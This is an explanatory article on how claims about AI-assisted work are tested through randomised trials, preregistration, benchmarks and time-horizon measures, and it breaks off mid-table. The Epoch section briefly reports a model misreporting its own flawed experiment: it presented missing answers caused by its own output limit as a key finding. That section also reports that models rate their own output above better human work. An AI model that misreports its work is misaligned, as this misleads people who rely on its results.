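# Testing claims about AI-assisted work: randomised trials, preregistration and reporting of gains and losses

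## What a claim about AI-assisted work says, and what it takes to test it

AI-assisted work is work that a person does with the help of an AI system, usually a chat assistant or a coding agent built on a large language model. Companies that sell these systems, researchers who study them and workers who use them all make claims about how much the systems help. Researchers test these claims by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who works with the tool, by scoring the AI system's own output on fixed tasks, and by studying records from workplaces that already use it. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with sixteen researchers experienced in running randomised trials, reports that governments and AI developers also use the trials to help decide how to release a new system.

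Even the number in an ordinary claim such as "this assistant makes analysts 40% faster" is ambiguous. It could mean that analysts need 40% less time, so a ten-hour report now takes six hours, or that they write 40% more reports per hour, so the same report takes a little over seven.

A reader also lacks other details, each of which can change the 40%. One is who the analysts were, since new hires may gain much more than veterans, or much less. The tasks could have been two-page summaries or three-week valuations. The vendor may since have replaced the version of the assistant the analysts used. The comparison group may have had no AI at all, a search engine, or last year's model. The analysts may have been timed with a stopwatch in a quiet room, or in an office with meetings and a deadline.

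### A comparison nobody can observe

The claim is causal. Its meaning is that analysts with the assistant finished sooner than the same analysts would have finished without it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out this comparison in a notation based on the work of the statistician Donald Rubin. Write $Y_t(u)$ for the outcome if person $u$ works with the tool (the treatment), and $Y_c(u)$ for the outcome if the same person works without it (the control). The effect of the tool on that person is

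$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

and nobody can observe both terms. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Having the same analyst do a job twice, once with AI and once without, doesn't isolate the effect of the AI. Someone who has already written a report on a company knows where the figures are, and will write it faster the second time with any tool or none. Repeating the test works well enough for a light switch, which was Holland's example, because the room behaves the same way from one minute to the next and the first flick doesn't affect the second.

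Casual evidence usually comes instead from comparing people who use the tool with people who don't. The invented example below shows the hours that each of a firm's six analysts would need for a standard report, with and without the tool.

| Analyst | Hours without the assistant | Hours with the assistant | Chooses to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 5 | yes |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | yes |
| Cleo | 8 | 7 | yes |
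| Dan | 9 | 8 | no |
| Eve | 10 | 9 | no |
| Finn | 11 | 10 | no |

The assistant saves each analyst exactly one hour, so if all six used it, their average time would fall from 8.5 hours to 7.5, a saving of about 12%. But the firm's manager sees only one time per analyst: 5, 6 and 7 hours for the three who used the assistant, and 9, 10 and 11 for the three who didn't. The users average six hours and the non-users ten, so the manager announces that the assistant makes analysts 40% faster.

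Three of the four hours in that gap have nothing to do with the assistant. Ada, Ben and Cleo were already three hours quicker on average before they touched it. Holland's algebra splits the observed gap in just this way, into the true effect plus the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway:

$$-4 = (-1) + (-3)$$

The second term is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people in the two groups differ. It can make a tool look better or worse than it is. If the three slowest analysts had been the ones using the assistant, the users would have averaged nine hours and the non-users seven, and a helpful tool would have looked harmful.

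Now suppose the manager draws three names from a hat and gives the assistant to those three. There are twenty possible draws, and the difference between the groups, averaged over all twenty, is exactly the true effect of one hour saved. This works because the draw doesn't depend on an analyst's speed, enthusiasm or any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure.

A single draw can still mislead. One of the twenty possible draws selects Ada, Ben and Cleo and reproduces the four-hour gap, and four make the assistant appear to slow people down. Random assignment removes the systematic error but not the chance error, which shrinks as the number of analysts grows. With sixty analysts in the same mix of speeds, about 95 draws in 100 give an estimated saving between roughly 0.1 and 1.9 hours. With six hundred, the range is about 0.7 to 1.3 hours.

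The trial estimates an average effect. An assistant that saved half the analysts three hours each and slowed the other half by one hour each would also save one hour on average, although no analyst in the firm would have saved exactly one hour.

### What researchers compare, and what they estimate

Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. In a trial of AI-assisted work, that other cause is the control condition, the way of working that researchers compare with AI-assisted work. Control conditions vary widely. Paskov and colleagues heard of studies that limit the control group to basic internet search, and of others that give it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so they already had some help when working without AI. The groups can also differ in more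 than access to AI. If the treatment group gets an assistant and a training course while the control group gets neither, researchers can't tell which of the two caused any difference in results. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) call this problem construct confounding in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

Researchers then have to state their estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. Training material from the ICH, the body that harmonises drug-trial rules across countries, describes an estimand as a summary of what the outcomes would be in the same patients under the different treatments. That is the unobservable comparison again, averaged over a population. For a trial with software developers, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*,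 defined theirs as

$$S = \frac{\text{average completion time with AI allowed}}{\text{average completion time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

so that −50% means half the time and +100% means twice the time.

The choice to use a ratio of averages can decide the result. Suppose AI cuts one task from ten hours to five and lengthens another from one hour to an hour and a half. The average of the two percentage changes is zero, but by the formula above AI reduced working time by 41%. The result also depends on when timing stops. The time to a first draft can be far shorter than the time to the final deliverable, which is the work the analyst hands over after all checking and repair.

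Participants also depart from the plan. In its drug-trial guidance, the FDA, the American regulator, asks researchers to plan for patients who stop the assigned treatment or take an additional one. In AI trials, some analysts never open the assistant, and some in the control group use a chatbot. The effect of having access to a tool can therefore differ from the effect of using it, and Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report the two separately. If access saves half an hour on average and only half the analysts use the tool, those who use it save about an hour, assuming that access does nothing for the rest and that nobody in the control group uses a chatbot. A firm deciding whether to buy licences for everyone probably cares about the average effect of access, which is half an hour.

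### How sure a trial can be

Researchers usually express uncertainty due to chance as a confidence interval, a range around the estimate. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers repeatedly computed 95% intervals in valid studies, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. This does not mean that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Many people draw more certain conclusions from confidence intervals than the intervals justify, according to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

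An interval that runs from 5% slower to 30% faster includes zero, but it isn't evidence that the tool has no effect, because it is also compatible with a large gain. The interval also accounts only for chance, not for bias from self-selection. If the manager had compared six thousand self-selected users and non-users, the interval around the 40% estimate would have been very narrow, but the estimate would have been just as wrong.

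Statistical power is the probability, before a study starts, that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A study detects an effect if a result at least as extreme as the one observed would be unlikely without any effect, conventionally with a probability below 5%. In the invented firm, a trial with sixty analysts has a power of about 60%, and a trial needs a little under a hundred analysts to reach 80%. For a smaller effect, of 0.4 standard deviations, Kelly and colleagues put the power of a trial with thirty people per group below 20%. That figure fits the stricter 0.5% cut-off they recommend for new claims. At the conventional 5%, the trial's power is about one in three, which is still poor.

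When a weak trial does find an effect, it also tends to exaggerate it. With only twenty-four analysts in the firm, the estimated saving would have to be around an hour and a half to be clearly distinguishable from zero, so a trial that found a clear saving would typically overstate the true saving by half or more. Even decent trials will sometimes seem to disagree. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two identical studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, there is a 32% chance that one detects it and the other doesn't.

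Researchers can gain statistical power without recruiting more people if they randomise tasks instead of people. A coin toss then decides, for each report, whether the analyst writes it with the assistant. A slow analyst no longer affects the result much, because his assisted reports are compared with his own unassisted ones. The list of tasks has to exist before the coin toss, as it did in the trial by Becker and colleagues. Otherwise, a worker with AI might split one job into three and appear to have done more.

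In task-level trials, workers who know that any task may end up in the no-AI condition can hold back the tasks they least want to do by hand. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole study eases this problem. But this design lowers statistical power and makes recruitment even harder, since fewer people will sign up if they may have to go without AI entirely. Task-level trials are also awkward where people apply what they learned from the assistant to their unassisted work. Where colleagues share templates and prompts, it may be best to randomise whole teams, though this lowers power further.

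### Four kinds of validity

Researchers commonly sort the ways a trial can go wrong using a scheme from a 2002 book by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. Kelly and colleagues apply this scheme to AI trials, and most of the examples here are theirs.

Construct validity is the extent to which a study measures what the claim is about. Word counts and grammar scores, for example, are poor measures of writing quality, because an assistant can produce long, grammatical padding.

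Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that the AI caused the difference it measured. Random assignment rules out most other explanations, but it can't prevent bias that arises afterwards. People in the control group may hear about the tool from colleagues and start using it, which shrinks the measured effect. They may also resent being left out and stop trying, which inflates it.

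External validity is the extent to which a trial's result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI versions. Even a flawless trial on short, well-defined coding problems may be a poor guide to software projects that take a team several days.

Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data support the stated size and certainty of the effect. Results from thirty analysts in five teams who swap prompts all day provide less information than results from thirty analysts who work independently. Researchers who treat the teammates' results as independent will report too narrow a confidence interval.

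The manager's 40% figure lacks internal validity, and neither a larger sample nor a better definition of a "report" would fix this. Improving one of the four kinds of validity can also weaken another. Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off in which long studies in real workplaces are closer to ordinary use but give the control group more chances to access the AI, while short, tightly controlled studies keep the groups separate but are less like real work.

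### Testing the worker and testing the tool

An uplift study is a trial or similar study of how access to AI changes people's performance. The name is misleading because the change may be negative, and Paskov and colleagues themselves call it a misnomer. Usage also varies. Kelly and colleagues found that OpenAI had used "uplift" for the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human worker involved.

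That second quantity is closer to what a benchmark measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score an AI system's own output. Suppose an assistant answers 85 of 100 financial questions correctly. We can't tell from that score how much faster it makes analysts, because that depends on which questions they ask, whether they notice the wrong answers and how long they take to fix them. Paskov and colleagues argue that benchmarks alone predict real-world effects poorly, partly because they often leave out the interaction with users. But researchers can rerun a benchmark whenever a new model appears, while an uplift study needs a new group of participants each time.

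In either kind of study, researchers can preregister their work by publishing a dated record of their questions, outcomes and planned analysis before they collect data.

Researchers disagree about which evidence should count most. Advocates of randomised trials with people hold that only random assignment can separate a tool's effects from differences between those who choose to use it and those who don't. Researchers who prefer to test AI systems directly on graded tasks answer that trials are small and slow, whereas graded tasks show what a system can do before people stop using it. Others put more trust in workplace records, arguing that claims about work are about real jobs over months, including the habits and deadlines that trials and benchmarks leave out.

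## The case for randomised trials with people

The selection effect that misled the manager of the invented firm can also arise between tasks. Suppose a programmer uses her coding assistant for work that suits it, such as writing routine tests, but not for an obscure bug that only she understands. Her assisted tasks might take half as long as the others even if the assistant saved her no time, because the routine tests would have been quicker anyway.

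Random assignment avoids two problems with other ways of measuring the effect of AI. When workers choose whether to use AI, statisticians can adjust for recorded differences between them, such as job grade or years of service, but not for unrecorded ones, such as enthusiasm or a programmer's reasons for using AI on one day and not the next. Comparing a firm's output before and after it buys an AI tool is unreliable because the firm also hires people and changes projects over the same months.

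Randomised trials are much more expensive than asking workers how much AI helped, but they don't rely on workers' guesses. A worker who has just finished a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it, and because she never does the same task both ways, she doesn't find out if she is wrong. Two of the trials below let us check such guesses, because the researchers recorded both the time taken and the workers' own estimates of how much AI had helped.

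### The first trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub, which makes Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft. In May and June 2022 the team hired 95 freelance programmers and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. The other 50 worked without it but could search the internet. Everyone had to write the same program, a toy HTTP server, which answers a browser's requests for pages. The team timed each programmer until the program passed twelve automatic tests, and faster programmers earned more, up to $160.

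Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The paper's phrase "55.8% faster" refers to this reduction in time. Measured in servers per hour, the Copilot group was more than twice as fast.

That is a very large effect, but it comes from one short task that needed no knowledge of an existing project. The average times also leave out everyone who didn't finish, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives. If Copilot helped some weak programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times raise the Copilot group's average, while the control group's average leaves out similar programmers who gave up. Peng and colleagues also didn't examine the quality of the code beyond the twelve tests.

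The next trial, on writing, did measure quality properly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) preregistered an online experiment with 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of registering.

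On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less. Experienced professionals from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and they scored the ChatGPT group's work 18% higher. People who had written poorly on the first task improved most. If anything, these figures understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group chose not to use it and between 10% and 20% of the control group did use it.

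Most participants who used ChatGPT saved time by submitting its text with little or no editing, and those who spent longer editing didn't get better grades. The result is hard to apply to other work because the tasks required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company, so participants had little to check. Noy and Zhang expected somewhat smaller gains in real jobs.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials with developers working in their real jobs. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer had offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers, or to some teams earlier than others. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023 and covered 4,867 developers. The main outcome was the weekly number of pull requests, which are finished pieces of code submitted for colleagues to review.

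Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two more emails, months later, to bring the figure to 42.5%. Soon afterwards developers in the control group began asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early. So Cui and colleagues used the random offer to estimate the effect on developers who took Copilot up because of it. They also made the comparison that a firm without a trial would have to make, between developers who had adopted Copilot and those who hadn't, allowing for each developer's usual output. The table gives both estimates of the change in weekly pull requests, with standard errors in brackets. (A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.)

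| Company | Comparing adopters with non-adopters | Using the random offer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +7.6% (2.5) | +27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | +52.7% (9.5) | +17.9% (18.7) |
| Unnamed manufacturer | +1.7% (2.5) | +54.0% (42.6) |
| All three combined | +6.2% (1.7) | +26.1% (10.3) |

The random offer supports neither the negligible effect at Microsoft nor the very large effect at Accenture that the left-hand column alone would strongly suggest. Selection seems to have exaggerated Copilot's benefit at Accenture and hidden it at the other two companies. However, the right-hand column is noisy enough that chance could explain much of the disagreement, and the two methods also describe somewhat different groups of adopters.

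The combined gain of 26% has an interval from about 6% to 46%, even with nearly five thousand developers. Cui and colleagues also report a second trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. That trial estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, but the estimate is so uncertain that we can learn almost nothing from it alone. Including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

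### METR's trial with experienced developers

By 2025, the trials mostly favoured AI, but each had an obvious weakness. Peng and colleagues had timed an artificial task, and Cui and colleagues had counted pull requests, which developers can split to raise the count. Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to time people who knew the work well on real tasks that nobody could redefine afterwards.

Becker and colleagues recruited sixteen developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They decided against bonuses for finished tasks, which might have tempted developers to split up their work or lower their standards.

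Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split large ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

If the toss allowed AI, the developer could use any AI tool, or none if none seemed useful. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search and edit files, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet models. METR supplied the subscription and half an hour of setup and training. If the toss ruled out AI, the developer could use a search engine but not generative AI.

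Developers reported how long they worked before submitting the code, and any further time they spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed it. The total therefore covered all their work up to the final version, including repairs to the AI's output. Developers also usually recorded their screens, so METR could check the reported times and who had actually used AI.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but part of that was bad luck in the coin tosses. Before the tosses, developers had forecast that the tasks in the AI group would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

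$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F_i$ is the forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the forecast fails to predict. The logarithms turn percentage changes into sums, so the effect of AI on a task of given difficulty is $e^{\beta} - 1$. This came to +19%, with a 95% interval METR gives as +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about two hours with it.

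Self-reported times are a weak point, but they don't seem to explain the slowdown. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. Cheating was also rare. METR's reviewers found three uses of AI in 54 recordings of tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

### What the developers believed

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, even with dozens of hours of work under both conditions behind them, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, whose predictions were less accurate, with average savings of 39% and 38%.

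The developers misjudged whether AI was helping them overall, but their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, with or without AI (about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also had some sense of which tasks suited AI, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time.

METR (2025) regards this misjudgement as a more robust finding than the slowdown itself, because the lower end of the interval, 2% slower, is close to no effect but still far from 20% faster. METR considered leading with the misjudgement when it published the trial, but decided that this would understate a slowdown it had actually measured, and which fit poorly with its earlier work on how capable AI systems were becoming.

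Workers do not always overestimate how much a tool helps them, so marking down their estimates would not reliably correct them. In the Copilot trial, Peng and colleagues asked participants how much Copilot had raised their productivity, and the average answer was 35%, well below the measured gain. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, also averaged 35% on a similar question, so using the tool for an hour apparently did not improve people's estimates of how much time it saved them.

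Across the wider literature, overestimates do look more common. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on coding assistants, finds that perceived gains are more positive than objectively measured ones. But because workers sometimes underestimate their gains, a firm that has only their estimates can't tell which way to correct them. Expert forecasts aren't a safe substitute either. Economists and machine-learning experts misjudged METR's result, and according to METR (2026), the findings of a later trial on novices doing laboratory biology surprised most of the specialists and forecasters consulted about it.

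### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing conclusive on the other ten.

Over-optimism is the most interesting of the five because it may be part of the cause of the slowdown as well as a finding. Developers were free to ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so having it available should never have slowed down a developer with perfect judgement. But a developer who wrongly believes that AI saves 20% of their time will keep using it even when it slows them down.

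Three more explanations concern the developers and their projects. The developers knew their code so well that AI had less to add, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, which made AI mistakes more likely. And much of what a contributor needs to know, such as why a strange-looking line must stay for the sake of old data, existed only in the developers' heads.

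The fifth is unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all of them reported having to modify its code. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time on AI tasks reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it.

One participant's published account is consistent with this. The participant maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript. The agent repeatedly failed to follow the project's conventions when it wrote tests, despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders, so the maintainer had to check each attempt and refine the instructions. When asked to implement a web standard, the models tended to reproduce older versions from their training instead of following the current text. One job the maintainer expected to take half an hour took more than four hours. The maintainer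 still found guiding the agent through repetitive work more engaging than typing it out, a bit like a game, which may explain why the work can feel faster even when it is slower.

Some of the unresolved explanations would make the slowdown less of a concern. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so perhaps their work was more thorough, although chance could easily explain the difference and longer code isn't necessarily better. Some found AI-assisted work less tiring, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. A developer might reasonably accept a somewhat longer task if it were easier, but a trial that measures only time can't show whether the easier work is worth the extra time.

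Inexperience with the tools is another possible explanation for the slowdown, but such a small trial provides little evidence about subgroups. The paper reported a speed-up for the one developer with more than fifty hours of Cursor experience, which suggested that practice might help. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over a hundred hours. AI had slowed him down, and including his tasks reduced the apparent gain from about 25% to about zero.

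### How far the result reaches

METR's trial had only sixteen developers. The width of its interval implies that a trial this precise has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI lengthens tasks by at least about 25% or shortens them by at least about 20%. If the true slowdown were 10%, the trial would miss it more than three times out of four. An estimated slowdown had to reach about 17% to be distinguishable from zero, so the estimate of 19% may well be too high. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data, reproduces the 19% but finds that a different method for small samples gives an interval that just includes zero.

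Random assignment also doesn't make the sixteen developers representative of others. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects, or for developers working on unfamiliar code. Keen users of AI may have declined to take part because they would have had to work without it on half of their tasks. This wouldn't bias the comparison among those who did take part, but the trial may well have missed the people AI helps most.

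The result also does not describe the tools of late 2026. Developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, usually one at a time, with an assistant they had to supervise closely. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but its follow-up trial could not establish by how much because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

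## The case for testing AI systems directly on graded work

A trial with people needs some participants who will work without AI, and METR's follow-up trial had too few of them. Scoring an AI system directly on a benchmark avoids this problem. Every model also gets the same tasks, so nobody can make a favoured tool look better by giving it the easier ones.

These tests can also keep pace with new models. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and law. By 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) had compared the latest models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

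Graded tests also suit work that AI does alone. If a company wants an agent to produce its monthly sales charts from start to finish, it needs to know how often the charts are good enough to use, since there is no worker to speed up.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark *GDPval* at OpenAI, also argue that testing what AI systems can do may show which work they could affect before many firms have tried them. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so statistics on adoption and output show the effects of a new technology late.

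### GDPval: experts compare the results

GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience turned work from their own jobs into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and used those 220 for its main results.

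Another expert in the same occupation then reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers its deliverable to the human one. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven 2024 and 2025 models that OpenAI tested, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

A win rate differs from a pass rate because a deliverable can lose a comparison and still be acceptable. OpenAI asked other experts to review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, and their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". In about 23% of these second reviews, the expert preferred GPT-5's version after all, while in roughly 3% the expert called it catastrophic, meaning that using it would do real harm, as a wrong diagnosis might. The blinding was also imperfect, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name in its deliverables.

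This kind of test also takes a lot of expert time. OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour each, grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, roughly four times what METR's sixteen developers spent on all the tasks in their trial. OpenAI also trained an automated grader. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agree with one another, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute.

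GDPval's requests are unusually complete. They specify where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing such details, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In an ordinary office, somebody has to supply that context, and GDPval doesn't measure the time this takes.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

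Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* by buying finished projects from freelancers, along with the client's brief and any files the freelancer had needed, and adding some projects from other sources. The 240 projects include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. A typical one took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that AI companies can't train on them.

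An evaluator compares the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decides whether it satisfies the brief equally well and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Three people evaluate each project separately, and the majority decides. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. An evaluation takes about eleven minutes on average, so grading a model on the whole private set takes only about 130 hours.

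The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Much of the failed work had basic faults, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video where the brief asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale AI, later reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, in a statement that Human Progress republished. The center had also improved the software through which the models work, so the models alone may not account for the whole rise.

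The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because almost all the projects failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex. Evaluators will then face more borderline cases, where the automation rate depends on their judgement.

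Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's on 39% of GDPval tasks, but GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. The index has longer projects than GDPval and much more design, video and 3D work, and GPT-5 couldn't always open and inspect what it had made. Each figure depends on which work the researchers included, so neither is the share of real work that GPT-5 could do in 2025. Both tests also leave out jobs that involve talking to a client or working in a team.

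Kan and colleagues think GDPval uses the wrong tasks for tracking the best models. GDPval selects occupations by their economic weight, but many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of a top model. GDPx therefore covers only fields where its makers expect such models to matter most. This is a sensible way to compare expensive models, though a high GDPx score would be weak evidence about office work in general.

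### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoided part of this problem by testing models on work it knew well. Its staff chose tasks they do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the AI's work by the standard they would apply to a colleague's. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a list of requirements, and the score is the share that the work meets. At 100%, Epoch would be content to automate the task. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the first round, in October 2026, tested six models on eleven tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

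In November Epoch repeated the test on six models, two of them new. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On one task, the analysis of a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

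The 17-point gap between the two new models is surprising because they have similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2's index score of 174 was a record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Kan and colleagues, testing in the same month, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx. A firm choosing between the two models would get a different answer from each test, and should probably trust the test whose tasks are most like the firm's own work.

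Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI does 65% of the job. They also note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who took over this draft would have to notice the mistake, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, which might take longer than starting over.

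Epoch also dropped one task, producing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping the task keeps the test hard, but the average score leaves out work that AI has already partly taken over.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Automated grading makes large benchmarks easy to rerun, but a grader with this bias could make new models look closer to human quality than they are.

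### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is the number of hours a human expert needs for tasks that the system completes about half the time. This is easier to picture than an abstract score, but estimating it requires tasks that the system sometimes fails.

Tasks that the latest models can't do are running out. In January 2026, METR noted that even its updated collection had relatively few of them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* how this makes METR's estimates less precise. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, the results can't show how much harder a task would have to be before the model failed, so the upper end of the interval rises sharply. METR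 also often has to guess how long a person would need for the longest tasks, because paying experts to spend several days on each one is expensive.

In METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models continued to improve quickly, but they were weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. One new task was to design evaluations that METR could use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse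 than people.

AI companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training rewards successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. These problems are also the cheapest to put in a benchmark. Automatically graded benchmarks therefore tend to contain the work at which AI is improving fastest, and someone who extrapolates from them to work that needs judgement will probably expect too much.

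### From a score to a claim about time

GDPval is a useful case for examining how to get from a score to a claim, because OpenAI published enough figures for anyone to retrace the reasoning. Experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task across the 220 tasks, and other professionals checked these reports. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and experts preferred its draft to the human deliverable 39% of the time.

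OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts", in a passage that *Counting the Bandages* quotes. The speed half of this claim compares the expert's time with the model's alone:

$$\frac{404}{4.5} \approx 90$$

for GPT-5, and more for some other models. But at 4.5 minutes the expert has only a draft that nobody has read. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also calculated how long the work would take if an expert reviewed each draft and redid the task from scratch whenever the draft wasn't good enough. They treated a draft as good enough if it beat the human deliverable, so 61% of GPT-5's drafts needed redoing:

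$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

This is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided, which saves about 11% of the time. If the expert kept asking for new drafts until one was good enough, the figure would be 1.39, which saves 28%. The table gives the results for all four OpenAI models in the analysis. A figure below 1 means the expert would have finished sooner without AI.

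| Model | Drafts that beat the expert's | Speed-up, model time only | Speed-up, one try, then redo | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
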